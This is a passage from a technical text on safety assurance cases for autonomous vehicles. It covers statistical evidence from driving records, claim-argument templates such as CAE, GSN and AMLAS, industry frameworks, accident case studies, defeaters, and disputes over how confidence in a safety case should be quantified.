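A prior of 92% may be reasonable for a slow vehicle in a closed mine, but nobody can have much confidence that a car on public roads has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues use an approximation for the car's first months on the road. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and wants 90% confidence in each stage. The horizon for further operation is then three times past operation. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, which makes 13 vehicle-months. The nine cars could then continue for another 39 vehicle-months, or just over four months.

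The approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 km a month, or a million kilometres, so it can guide a pilot project but not a national launch. It also assumes that the added cars drive in the same way and in the same conditions as the first ones, but developers often expand into new cities and update the software as they add cars.

### Evidence from an old version or another place

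Each update raises the question of how much the old mileage is still worth. Zhao and colleagues assume that the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. The miles the new version needs for the same claim depend on the confidence that it is no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
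|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the old version also had a strong prior of its own, while the new version has only the comparison. Beyond some point, more safe driving by the old version also reduces confidence in the new one, because if the old version looks almost perfect, the unlikely case that the new one is worse becomes easier to believe.

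*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) avoids this with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement, that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. Adding an independent safety monitor could justify the assumption if analysis shows that the monitor prevents some failures and causes none. Confidence in the new version then rises steadily with the old version's safe mileage, up to a ceiling. Before the new version has driven at all, the ceiling equals the confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

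Even unlimited experience with the old version has limited value when the assessor is only moderately confident that the new version is an improvement. At 90% confidence in the improvement, the formula for the ceiling gives 69 million further miles to reach 95%, the same as for a car with 90% prior confidence and no earlier version. The assumption of improvement is also hard to justify for a retrained network, unless replayed recordings show that it seldom misses vehicles that the old one detected.

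The same problem arises when the place or season changes but the car does not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they use this difference to support 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They then assess the claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They report that 200 failure-free summer scenarios give a guaranteed confidence of 84.4% in this claim, and that adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They estimate that the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

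Their stated assumptions do not guarantee these figures. One prior that fits all the assumptions assigns a 10% probability to the car never failing in winter but failing slightly too often in summer. Under this prior, confidence is only 84.7% with the winter evidence and 82.7% without it. As winter evidence accumulates, confidence under this prior also eventually falls, as in Zhao and colleagues' example. An assessor should therefore recalculate the exchange rate before using it, or justify the stronger assumption of unconditional improvement. Comparing the weather may not be enough to justify that assumption, since summer also brings low evening sun, more cyclists and other conditions that the winter recordings may hardly contain.

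## Putting the argument together

By this point, engineers have a safety target, budgets for the hazard scenarios, limits for the components, test results and driving records. They still have to explain how these together support the claim that the car is safe, because nobody can tell that from a test report alone. Dong and colleagues offer a template for this argument in Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation.

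### From "acceptably safe" to one component

The template begins with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and works down to the evidence:

1. "Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the author replaces the claim with "the system satisfies all its safety requirements".
2. The author splits the requirements by time, since a car that satisfies them at release must still do so later. The author also separates qualitative requirements, such as prescribed working methods, from quantitative ones, such as a maximum failure rate.
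3. A fault tree divides the quantitative requirements among the components.
4. For an object detector, "safe enough" becomes a list of properties. Dong and colleagues develop only reliability and leave others, such as security, open.
5. The detector has to classify an object when it first comes into view, locate it, do so in time, and then track it. Each function needs its own claim.
6. The claim about classification becomes a number: with a stated confidence, the pmi is below the limit from the fault tree. Only safety-related misclassifications count.
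7. The four steps of their assessment method, from dividing the inputs into cells to adding up the results, supply the evidence.

This chain of argument depends on three side-claims. The first replacement is justified only if the requirements are sufficient, so the author has to show that they are well-defined, complete and valid under an accepted principle such as ALARP.

The component limits are correct only if the fault tree is complete, a side-claim that Dong and colleagues leave undeveloped. In the invented underwater robot example, the classifier is allowed to fail in up to 0.8% of approaches to a pipeline. If the tree omitted a navigation fault that brings the robot too close in 5 of 100,000 approaches, the correct limit would be 0.3%, and testing the classifier would not reveal the mistake.

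The estimated pmi is credible only if the engineers applied the assessment method properly and its assumptions hold. The template presents each modelling assumption as a side-claim that needs its own justification. For the classifier in the Siemens competition, the estimated pmi (0.49%) was lower than the test error (1.8%), so an assessor should make further checks before accepting the side-claim that the method labelled the empty cells correctly.

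### Five kinds of argument step

CAE restricts authors to five kinds of step, which researchers identified by analysing real safety cases. Each has a typical weak point:

| Step | What the author does | Example from the partly blocked lane | What the side-claim must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Rarely fatal" becomes "at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour" | The precise claim captures what the vague one meant |
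| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | Detection on the test track stands for detection on the road | The track runs represent real encounters |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Avoiding the vehicle requires perception, voter and brakes to work | No part is missing |
| Calculation | Derives a value from other values | The voting formula combines three miss probabilities | The formula fits the system |
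| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to a record | A test report shows how many vehicles the camera missed | The record is accurate and relevant |

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the same steps in their templates for the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. They often omit the side-claims to save space, but warn that a real case must state them explicitly.

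Naming the steps also helps separate deductive from inductive reasoning. A calculation is deductive, so its result must be true if the inputs and the side-claim are true. A test result supports a claim inductively and leaves some doubt even if everyone did their work correctly. An author who labels a step "calculation" should therefore not hide a judgement in it, such as the assumption that three channels fail independently.

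### The case for the partly blocked lane

This example uses BMW's illustrative figures and two invented ones: parts other than perception are allotted 1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter, a fifth of the failure limit, and up to 0.1% of each channel's misses may affect all three channels. Each channel may then miss at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles. The earlier limit of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ per channel applied only if perception used the whole failure limit and the channels shared no misses.

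| No. | Claim | Support | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car is acceptably safe when a stopped vehicle partly blocks its lane | Claims 2 and 3 | Open |
| 2 | In this scenario, the car meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and integrity level B | Claims 4 and 11 | Open |
| 3 | Side-claim: meeting both requirements is enough | Hazard analysis, sum of all budgets, experience with level B | Partly supported |
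| 4 | Imperfect performance causes at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour | Calculation from claims 5 and 6 | Open |
| 5 | The car has at most 0.02 such encounters per hour, and at most 1 in 10 collisions is fatal | Fleet data, accident statistics | Supported |
| 6 | The car fails to avoid the vehicle in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters | Claims 7 and 10 | Open |
| 7 | Two or more channels miss it in at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters | Calculation from claims 8 and 9 | Open |
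| 8 | Each channel misses at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles | 1,000 test-track runs with 0, 1 and 2 misses | Not shown |
| 9 | Side-claim: at most 0.1% of a channel's misses affect all three | Different sensor principles, separate training data | Undeveloped |
| 10 | Voter, brakes, lane estimate and speed measurement together fail in at most 10⁻⁷ of encounters | Simplicity of the voter; nothing yet for the rest | Undeveloped |
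| 11 | Developers followed the methods for level B | Code analysis, tests that execute every line and branch | Supported if the records are complete |

GSN has a symbol for an undeveloped claim, which is one that still needs support. Marking such claims is better than leaving them out, because a reader of a diagram without claim 10 would assume that only perception can fail.

The case currently fails at claim 8 because the 95% upper limits from the track runs are 13 to 27 times the permitted miss probability. Engineers would need about 13,000 runs without a miss, or 130 days of testing at 100 runs a day. Each run tests all three channels at once, but a channel with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 vehicles would have almost no chance of passing. A few thousand more runs would not settle claim 9 either, because testing such a small share of common misses directly would take about 13 million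 encounters.

Werling and colleagues support the quantitative claim with a simulation instead of the voting formula so that they can count late detections correctly. This changes the side-claims, because whoever writes the assurance case now has to show that the simulation model behaves like the car. Werling and colleagues suggest running some of the simulated encounters with the actual vehicle and comparing the results.

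The first simulation showed far too high a risk, so BMW's engineers limited the car's speed relative to the neighbouring lane. The case therefore needs a new claim that the car always stays within this limit, and a new simulation as evidence that the limit is strict enough. Werling and colleagues give no figure for the remaining risk in their example.

A finished case reads from top to bottom, but engineers go back and forth many times while writing it. Werling and colleagues advise starting the validation loop early, using assumptions from previous projects in place of evidence. An early version of the table would have shown, before anyone booked the track, that claim 8 needed thousands of track runs.

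### Combining numbers with judgement

Most new systems have no statistical evidence that the whole car meets its target, so the assurance case's author has to combine measured rates for some parts with qualitative arguments for others. The table gives no rate for software faults. Claim 11 describes how developers worked, and claim 3 includes the assumption that such work keeps faults rare enough, an assumption Werling and colleagues base on experience. ISO 26262 also does not require a numerical evaluation of random hardware failures at level B. The 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour in claim 4 therefore covers only imperfect performance, and the author should say so beside the number.

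Even without probabilities, engineers can use a fault tree to find which parts need the strongest evidence. They list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the hazard. For the partly blocked lane, these include the failure of any two of the three channels. The voter and the brakes can each cause the hazard by failing alone, as can the lane estimate if all three channels use it, so these parts need the strongest evidence.

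In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller applied this kind of analysis to a Siemens rover that detects pedestrians with a neural network and measures distances with ultrasound. The trees include "deficiencies", each pairing a component's weakness with the condition that triggers it, such as a camera detector's difficulty with glare and the glare itself. The analysis showed where protection was missing, but in 2023 Zeller had no method for assigning probabilities to deficiencies. BMW's framework has since provided one for conditions that engineers can reproduce on a test track or find in fleet data.

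Engineers can also calculate how wrong a qualitative claim may be before the numerical claim above it fails. If the channels share 1% of their misses instead of 0.1%, perception fails in about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, six times the limit in claim 7. But if tests showed that each channel misses at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ of vehicles, which would take about 60,000 runs without a miss, the limit would hold even if the channels shared 0.8% of their misses. Better statistical evidence for claim 8 would then make the argument depend less on the engineers' judgement about claim 9.

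Engineers also need to combine the confidence levels of four statistical results, the exposure estimate and the three channel tests. If each has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 20%. To keep that chance to 5%, engineers could use 98.75% confidence for each, which would raise the number of track runs from 13,000 to 19,000. Betschinske and colleagues follow the same principle when they split an accepted rate of wrong behaviour into two factors. They use an upper confidence bound for one factor so that the overall confidence level still holds, and they warn that overlooked dependencies can invalidate the result.

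Where no absolute rate is available, a comparison may help. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose five types of argument for AI, including comparative arguments. They point out that many AI systems can only be compared with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. For a retrained camera network, the safety case could include the claim that the network detects every stopped vehicle its predecessor detected in the same recordings. This supports a claim that the update did no harm, but does not show whether the predecessor was good enough.

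### AMLAS for a learned component

Dong and colleagues' template describes the finished argument but gives little guidance on how to gather its evidence while developing a network. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for this purpose. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a detector for stop signs:

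| Stage | Main products | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of system and environment, safety requirements for the component | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements that developers can test on a network, and reasons why they suffice | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate datasets, a record of how they were made | Remove German signs that do not exist on British roads |
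| 4. Learning | Network, log of design decisions, internal test results | Choose among trained versions by weighing missed signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that developers have not used | Find how much fog the detector tolerates |
| 6. Deployment | List of assumptions, integration tests | Repeat tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

At each stage, engineers also fill in a ready-made GSN argument pattern with the details of their component. The six completed patterns together form the safety case for that component.

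The quantitative requirement comes from outside AMLAS and enters in stage 1. Paterson and colleagues would start with the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that a careful and competent driver might be allowed, and divide it by the number of signs the car encounters. They would then use the frame rate and the car's decision software to work out how many frames the detector must get right. They give only the resulting 95% and treat the vehicle-level analysis as largely outside AMLAS, whose argument pattern records it as an assumption. A builder therefore needs a fault tree to get a sound figure for stage 1.

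The example doesn't adequately justify the step from 95% of frames to a mean average precision of 0.90. A detector could find 90% of stop signs without any false alarms and never find the other 10%. Its average precision for stop signs would be 0.90, so it would pass the test in stage 2 but fail the 95% requirement from stage 1. Paterson and colleagues require a justification that the threshold satisfies the original requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. Measuring the share of detected signs directly would be simpler.

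The safety case also has to connect the 95% figure to whole encounters, because a detector can meet it even if it misses one sign in twenty for the whole encounter. Salay and colleagues' linking argument from frame errors to crashes could provide this connection. The example's limit on false detections raises a similar issue, because less than 1% of frames, at ten frames per second, still allows about one false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The software that decides when to brake must filter out nearly all of them, and the safety case needs a claim that it does.

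Stage 5 calls for test data that over-represents difficult conditions, such as fog combined with a partly hidden sign. This data is good for finding weaknesses, but engineers have to reweight the results to match the operational profile before comparing them with a limit from a fault tree.

AMLAS is most useful as a guide to which records to keep. Developers who write down why they chose a dataset or a network don't have to reconstruct those decisions when they produce their evidence. Engineers have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, wildfire alerts and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, and Paterson and colleagues say it must be combined with guidance for the whole system, such as ISO 21448.

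### Other templates and UL 4600

Bloomfield and colleagues cover more of the system than AMLAS does, with templates for requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. Dong and colleagues took their argument about sufficient requirements from this work. The monitor template has separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour, so it suits a car with a checker and a fallback. Each template includes possible objections that users should answer. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their templates as scaffolding and expect users to do much of the reasoning themselves.

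Anyone writing an assurance case still needs a way to tell whether anything is missing. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, proposes a grid for this. The grid divides the work into requirements, testing and operation, and each of these into smaller steps. For every step, the writer considers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "measurement" during testing, for example, the writer might notice that nobody has checked the reference positions on the test track.

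The grid suits Wayve's end-to-end networks, which may have no separate perception component for engineers to assign a limit to. It helps authors avoid forgetting a topic, but a full grid does not show that the evidence in each field is strong enough. Chen and colleagues also criticise Dong and colleagues for not fully explaining how the argument about a learned component fits into the case for the whole system. This criticism is only partly fair, because the upper half of that template makes the connection, although the connection is weakest at the undeveloped claim about the fault tree.

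Bloomfield and colleagues place UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, among the standards that set high-level objectives and call for a structured safety or assurance case, without prescribing exactly how to meet the objectives. ISO 26262, in contrast, prescribes working methods for each integrity level. Under an approach like that of UL 4600, the developer derives a limit such as 5 × 10⁻⁷ from its own analysis, and the assessor has to judge the reasoning behind it.

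A public reference case can help with that judgement. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) traces developers' arguments to cases that others have reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and then evaluates the evidence separately. The comparison can reveal a missing claim about the brakes, but it cannot show whether 10⁻⁷ is the right limit for them.

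### What Waymo and Aurora publish

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) presents Waymo's approach, which divides the claim that there is no unreasonable risk into layers. Its acceptance criteria for hazards in driving behaviour take account of how severe the harm could be and the car's role in the conflict. The approach also includes a Case Credibility Assessment, which Waymo (2023) says helps structure the argument systematically.

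The more recent version, which Waymo (2025) summarised in June 2025, has twelve acceptance criteria for deciding whether a release is ready. Waymo holds that no single metric is enough to decide this, and combines qualitative and quantitative signals from several methods. Each criterion guides the approval decision and contributes to a broader safety case, according to the company's statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). After deployment, Waymo compares its predictions with the cars' record.

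That record is unusually large. In September, Waymo (2026) reported 270 million autonomous miles, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. In the same post, Waymo still referred readers to the acceptance criteria. Few developers can offer this kind of statistical evidence for a whole system, and even Waymo needs other evidence before it deploys a new release.

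These published figures describe the whole car. An outsider cannot learn from them how many stopped vehicles the lidar may miss or how often the lidar and cameras miss the same one. In November, Waymo (2025) announced an audit by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, which examined whether the methods and processes behind the safety case were robust. A good process makes it more likely that limits on these misses exist and that someone checks them, but the announcement gives no component failure rates.

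Aurora, which operates self-driving trucks, publishes more of its argument's structure. The top claim of Aurora's framework is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five principles divide this claim, and slides by Aurora (2024) give the number of claims under each:

| Principle | What it covers | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | Normal operation | 239 |
| Fail-safe | Faults and failures | 45 |
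| Continuously improving | Finding and correcting safety problems | 57 |
| Resilient | Foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
| Trustworthy | The company itself | 40 |

The 460 claims cover far more than a fault tree does, and the evidence for them can be a test result, a peer review, an audit or an assessment. A truck's sensors could meet every numerical limit while its operator ignored reports of near misses, and the claims about continuous improvement address that possibility. In one of these, Aurora claims that it measures and analyses safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. This claim, the top claim and the five principles contain no threshold, so a reader cannot tell what indicator value would lead Aurora to stop its trucks.

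Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) keeps the same principles and has chapters on redundancy, safety performance indicators and release decisions. Aurora says it has completed safety cases for several releases. The public framework sets out what the argument must achieve and lets engineering teams choose how to support it. A team could therefore support a claim about perception with a limit derived from a fault tree, but also with scenario tests or expert review.

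Both companies may well have detailed component limits that they keep confidential. BMW's published framework does show the calculation in detail, but only with illustrative numbers. A regulator with access to a confidential case could ask for the limit on each safety-critical component alongside the test result that is supposed to meet it.

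## Reviewing the case and keeping it valid in operation

The example case for the partly blocked lane has only eleven claims, but the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *LLMs as Judges*, describes the four review stages in the GSN standard: understand the argument, check the notation, check that the argument is complete enough to judge, and then try to defeat it. Reviewers who have to search hundreds of pages for the argument may get no further than criticising its presentation. If the case has a numerical target, they can instead trace one number at a time, from the target down to the test report that supports it.

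### Checks from target to evidence

It makes sense to start at the top, because a mistake in the target makes every limit below it wrong.

| Check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| 1. The target applies to the conditions in which the system operates | The human crash rate includes rain, but the system stays off in rain |
| 2. All budgets, accepted risks and the reserve fit within the target | One budget has grown and no other has shrunk |
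| 3. Each limit keeps its unit, or the case shows the conversion | A limit per encounter reappears as a limit per hour |
| 4. Failures are independent wherever the case multiplies their probabilities | An AND gate or voting formula has no evidence about shared causes |
| 5. The definition of failure covers everything that could cause the hazard | The car could crash while every component meets its requirement |
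| 6. The evidence comes from the released software | The test report and the car show different version numbers |
| 7. The tests resemble actual use | The system may drive in tunnels, but few test encounters took place in one |
| 8. The result supports the stated confidence | The report gives an average, but the claim needs an upper limit |

The second check is simple addition, but the figures may be in different documents. The example budgets add up to the target of 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Suppose one team raises the budget for the partly blocked lane by 0.5 × 10⁻⁹, and nobody tells the team working on vehicles that cut in to lower its budget by the same amount. Both teams' documents look correct, but the total is 10% over the target.

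Mixing up units can do more damage. The car has only 0.02 encounters per hour. If the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter becomes 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour in a specification, the specification allows the car to fail in 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, which is 50 times the correct limit.

For the fifth check, reviewers can look for gaps in the requirements by trying to imagine a crash in which no component violates its requirement. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a case in which a lane detector finds markings that no longer apply because roadworkers have removed them. It measures the distance to these markings correctly, but the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. A limit on measurement error would not prevent this.

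If the version numbers differ, the older evidence may still count, but the case then needs a separate argument for how much.

### Two accidents

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the fleet a few years earlier. When the company presented the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly. According to the review, many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

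A reviewer could have found the open hazards by counting them. The assumption behind the exercise is harder to see from the documents, but a reviewer has reason to be suspicious of a case that never led anyone to change the design or restrict the system's use.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with no safety case was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so could not predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its response by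 one second, a delay meant to prevent needless braking.

The sensors did detect the pedestrian, so a requirement to detect pedestrians early enough would not have covered this failure. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and was relying on the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The company had no formal safety plan and rarely checked recordings of its drivers. A safety case would have needed a claim that drivers react in time, and a reviewer would have found almost no evidence for it.

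### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. GSN has symbols for two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, for example that the car hit a stopped vehicle in a test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, if all the test-track vehicles were clean, the tests provide little evidence about dirty ones.

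Assurance 2.0 is a method that makes defeaters a regular part of writing and reviewing a case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe three layers of assessment:

1. The assessor checks the logic. Each claim must follow from the claims below it and the side-claim, and the evidence must justify the claims it supports.
2. The assessor looks for defeaters. The authors must defeat each one in turn, for example with new evidence, or accept it as a remaining doubt and show that its risk is negligible.
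3. Only then may the assessor estimate confidence as a number.

The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Nobody can prove that such information doesn't exist, so this is best read as a requirement to keep looking until nothing new turns up. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also calls for keeping the defeaters and their answers in the case, so that a later reviewer doesn't have to rediscover them.

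Assurance 2.0 separates what the evidence is from what it means. "The camera missed no vehicle in 1,000 runs" is a measured claim, and "the camera misses few enough vehicles" is the useful claim it should support. To see how well the evidence $E$ distinguishes a true claim $C$ from a false one, the assessor can calculate:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

Passing a test is weak evidence that a component is good if a bad component would often pass too. Suppose a good camera misses 1 in 10,000 vehicles and a bad one misses 1 in 1,000. The good camera has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a miss, and the bad one has a 37% chance, so this result is only about 2.5 times as likely with the good camera. Completing 5,000 runs without a miss is 90 times as likely with the good camera.

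### Defeater cards

Reviewers often record defeaters too briefly for anyone else to use. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that some published defeaters amount to little more than "unless it doesn't work". After reviewing 46 papers, they drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and turned them into a one-page card. It records the version and status of the defeater and answers six questions. A card for the partly blocked lane might contain these invented entries:

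| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Challenges claim 9, that at most 0.1% of a channel's misses affect all three channels. Low flatbed trailers may be hard for every sensor to detect |
| Why? | The track tests included no flatbed trailers |
| Who? | Two perception engineers and an accident analyst |
| When? | At night, if the trailer's lights are off |
| Where? | Object tracking in all three channels |
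| How? | Add flatbed trailers to the track tests and keep claim 9 open until the results arrive |

Gohar and colleagues' example is a drone that uses several sensors to avoid other aircraft. According to the card, partly hidden objects and radar clutter can make the sensors disagree, so that the drone wavers between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The proposed remedy, to stop the camera from pointing near the sun, helps against glare but not against radar clutter. The card also reports that delays of more than 1.5 seconds violated a two-second requirement, without explaining how. A reviewer can spot both problems within minutes because the card puts the doubt and the remedy side by side.

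Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards for seven systems, but have not yet tested whether reviewers find more faults when they use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many trivial doubts, answers them all and leaves out the serious ones. The number of defeaters a team has resolved is therefore a poor measure of a case's quality. A reviewer can write a few defeaters before reading the team's list, then check whether the list includes them.

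### Confidence in a claim and probability of failure

The claim "the camera misses at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles" puts an upper limit on the camera's miss rate. If an assessor is 95% confident in the claim, the remaining 5% is doubt about whether that limit holds. It is not a failure probability, so it does not belong in the fault tree.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that connects the two kinds of number:

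$$R = P_{\text{ok}}\,R_{\text{ok}} + (1 - P_{\text{ok}})\,R_{\neg\text{ok}}$$

Here $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the confidence that the argument is correct, $R_{\text{ok}}$ is the risk if it is correct, and $R_{\neg\text{ok}}$ is the risk estimated without relying on it. Suppose the case for the partly blocked lane claims 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and the assessor is 95% confident in it. If $R_{\neg\text{ok}}$ is 10⁻⁷, the overall estimate is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, six times the budget. Most of that estimate comes from doubt about the argument rather than from the calculated risk, as in Strigini's airliner example. Keeping the contribution from doubt below a tenth of the budget would require 99.9% confidence.

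### The dispute over confidence numbers

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in each piece of evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve of these methods. Five use Bayesian networks, six use theories of evidence that also represent disbelief or ignorance, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the original examples where they could and then changed the inputs. Nine of the methods gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had no suitable example.

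Graydon and Holloway examined an argument that covered 21 hazards. When they replaced the good evidence for one hazard with evidence that it was not under control, the score for "the system is safe" fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the score fell to 0.08. In another method, the checklist for the hazard log covers whether someone independent checked the log and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two engineers who checked each other's work could get full marks even if that information showed they were both incompetent.

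Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these examples would never reach the calculation in Assurance 2.0. An assessor would notice the uncontrolled hazard during the first two layers and stop until the developers had dealt with it. For arguments that pass, they multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. The table compares this with a Bayesian-network method from 2012, for an argument whose side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete:

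| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, 2012 method | Bloomfield and Rushby's method |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09%, but they would reject the argument first |

Their results are clearly more sensible here, but less convincing where an argument has many parts. They used to multiply confidence in all the subclaims, or add up the doubts, but found both methods too pessimistic. With ten subclaims at 95% confidence each, multiplying gives 60% confidence overall and adding up the doubts gives 50%. They now favour a weighted average when the subclaims cover separate parts of a problem.

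Suppose a case covers twenty equally weighted hazards, with 99% confidence for nineteen and 80% for the last. The average is 98%, but if the claims are independent, the probability that all twenty are true is only 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that a claim is true, so 98% is too high for a parent claim that all the hazards are under control. They expect assessors to notice and investigate the 80%, which works only if assessors look at the individual values as well as the average.

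Graydon and Holloway also complain that an average depends on how finely the author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true of tests, but a single proof covering ten hazards is as convincing for each hazard as for all ten together, so splitting the claim by hazard would still raise the average.

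There is little evidence on how well any such method works in practice. In one experiment, 31 students assessed example arguments. Their ratings differed from the method's results by about one step on a five-step scale, and their own ratings varied by about as much when they repeated an assessment. Graydon and Holloway propose better tests, which would check whether different people reach similar results for the same system and whether cases with high scores are followed by fewer accidents. In their reply, Bloomfield and Rushby explain how their method avoids the known counterexamples, but they report no such tests.

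The two sides disagree less in practice than their tone suggests. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little meaning to the absolute value calculated for a high-level claim and use such values for comparison, partly because reliable inputs are hard to get. An assessor can therefore reasonably use the calculation to find the weakest part of a case or to choose the most helpful extra test, but should not use it to decide whether a car may go on sale.

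### Watching the assumptions behind the numbers

Werling and colleagues write that traffic may change after release, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. A manufacturer therefore has to keep checking the assumptions behind each number:

| Number in the example case | Assumption | What the fleet can report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 encounters per hour | Traffic resembles the original recordings | Encounters per hour on each road section |
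| Each channel misses at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ of vehicles | The test track resembles the road | Vehicles that two channels see and the third does not |
| At most 0.1% of a channel's misses affect all three | The sensors fail for different reasons | Vehicles that only one channel sees |

A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 200 hours a year would have 400,000 such encounters. If every channel is exactly at its limit, the fleet should record about 280 encounters a year in which only one channel misses the vehicle. If the channels are otherwise independent, two should miss the same vehicle, while the third sees it, only about once in 16 years. Two such cases in one year would be strong evidence of a shared weakness. Someone has to check the recordings, since a vehicle that only one channel reports may not exist. If all three channels miss a vehicle, the car records nothing unusual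 until it crashes or the driver intervenes.

BMW, for example, monitors minimal risk manoeuvres, in which the car brings itself to a controlled stop. A dedicated team analyses all of them around the clock. If they cluster in a region or on a road section, criteria set in advance require BMW to switch the system off there immediately. Werling and colleagues say the production system operates within expected norms, but they publish neither the criteria nor the figures.

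Such a criterion has to allow for chance. Suppose that each of 1,000 road sections normally sees two of these stops a month. If eight stops in a month trigger a shutdown, chance alone will close about one section every month. With a threshold of ten, this happens about once in 21 months, but the team will react later to a real problem.

The car also has to detect when it leaves its operational design domain. BMW's example system must hand over to the driver in rain, so the case needs a claim about how quickly the car detects rain. Suppose the car drives in undetected rain for 0.1% of its operating time, and each channel misses ten times as many vehicles in rain. Even if the channels are independent, two of them will miss the same vehicle about 100 times as often, so driving in undetected rain adds about 10% to the risk from missed vehicles.

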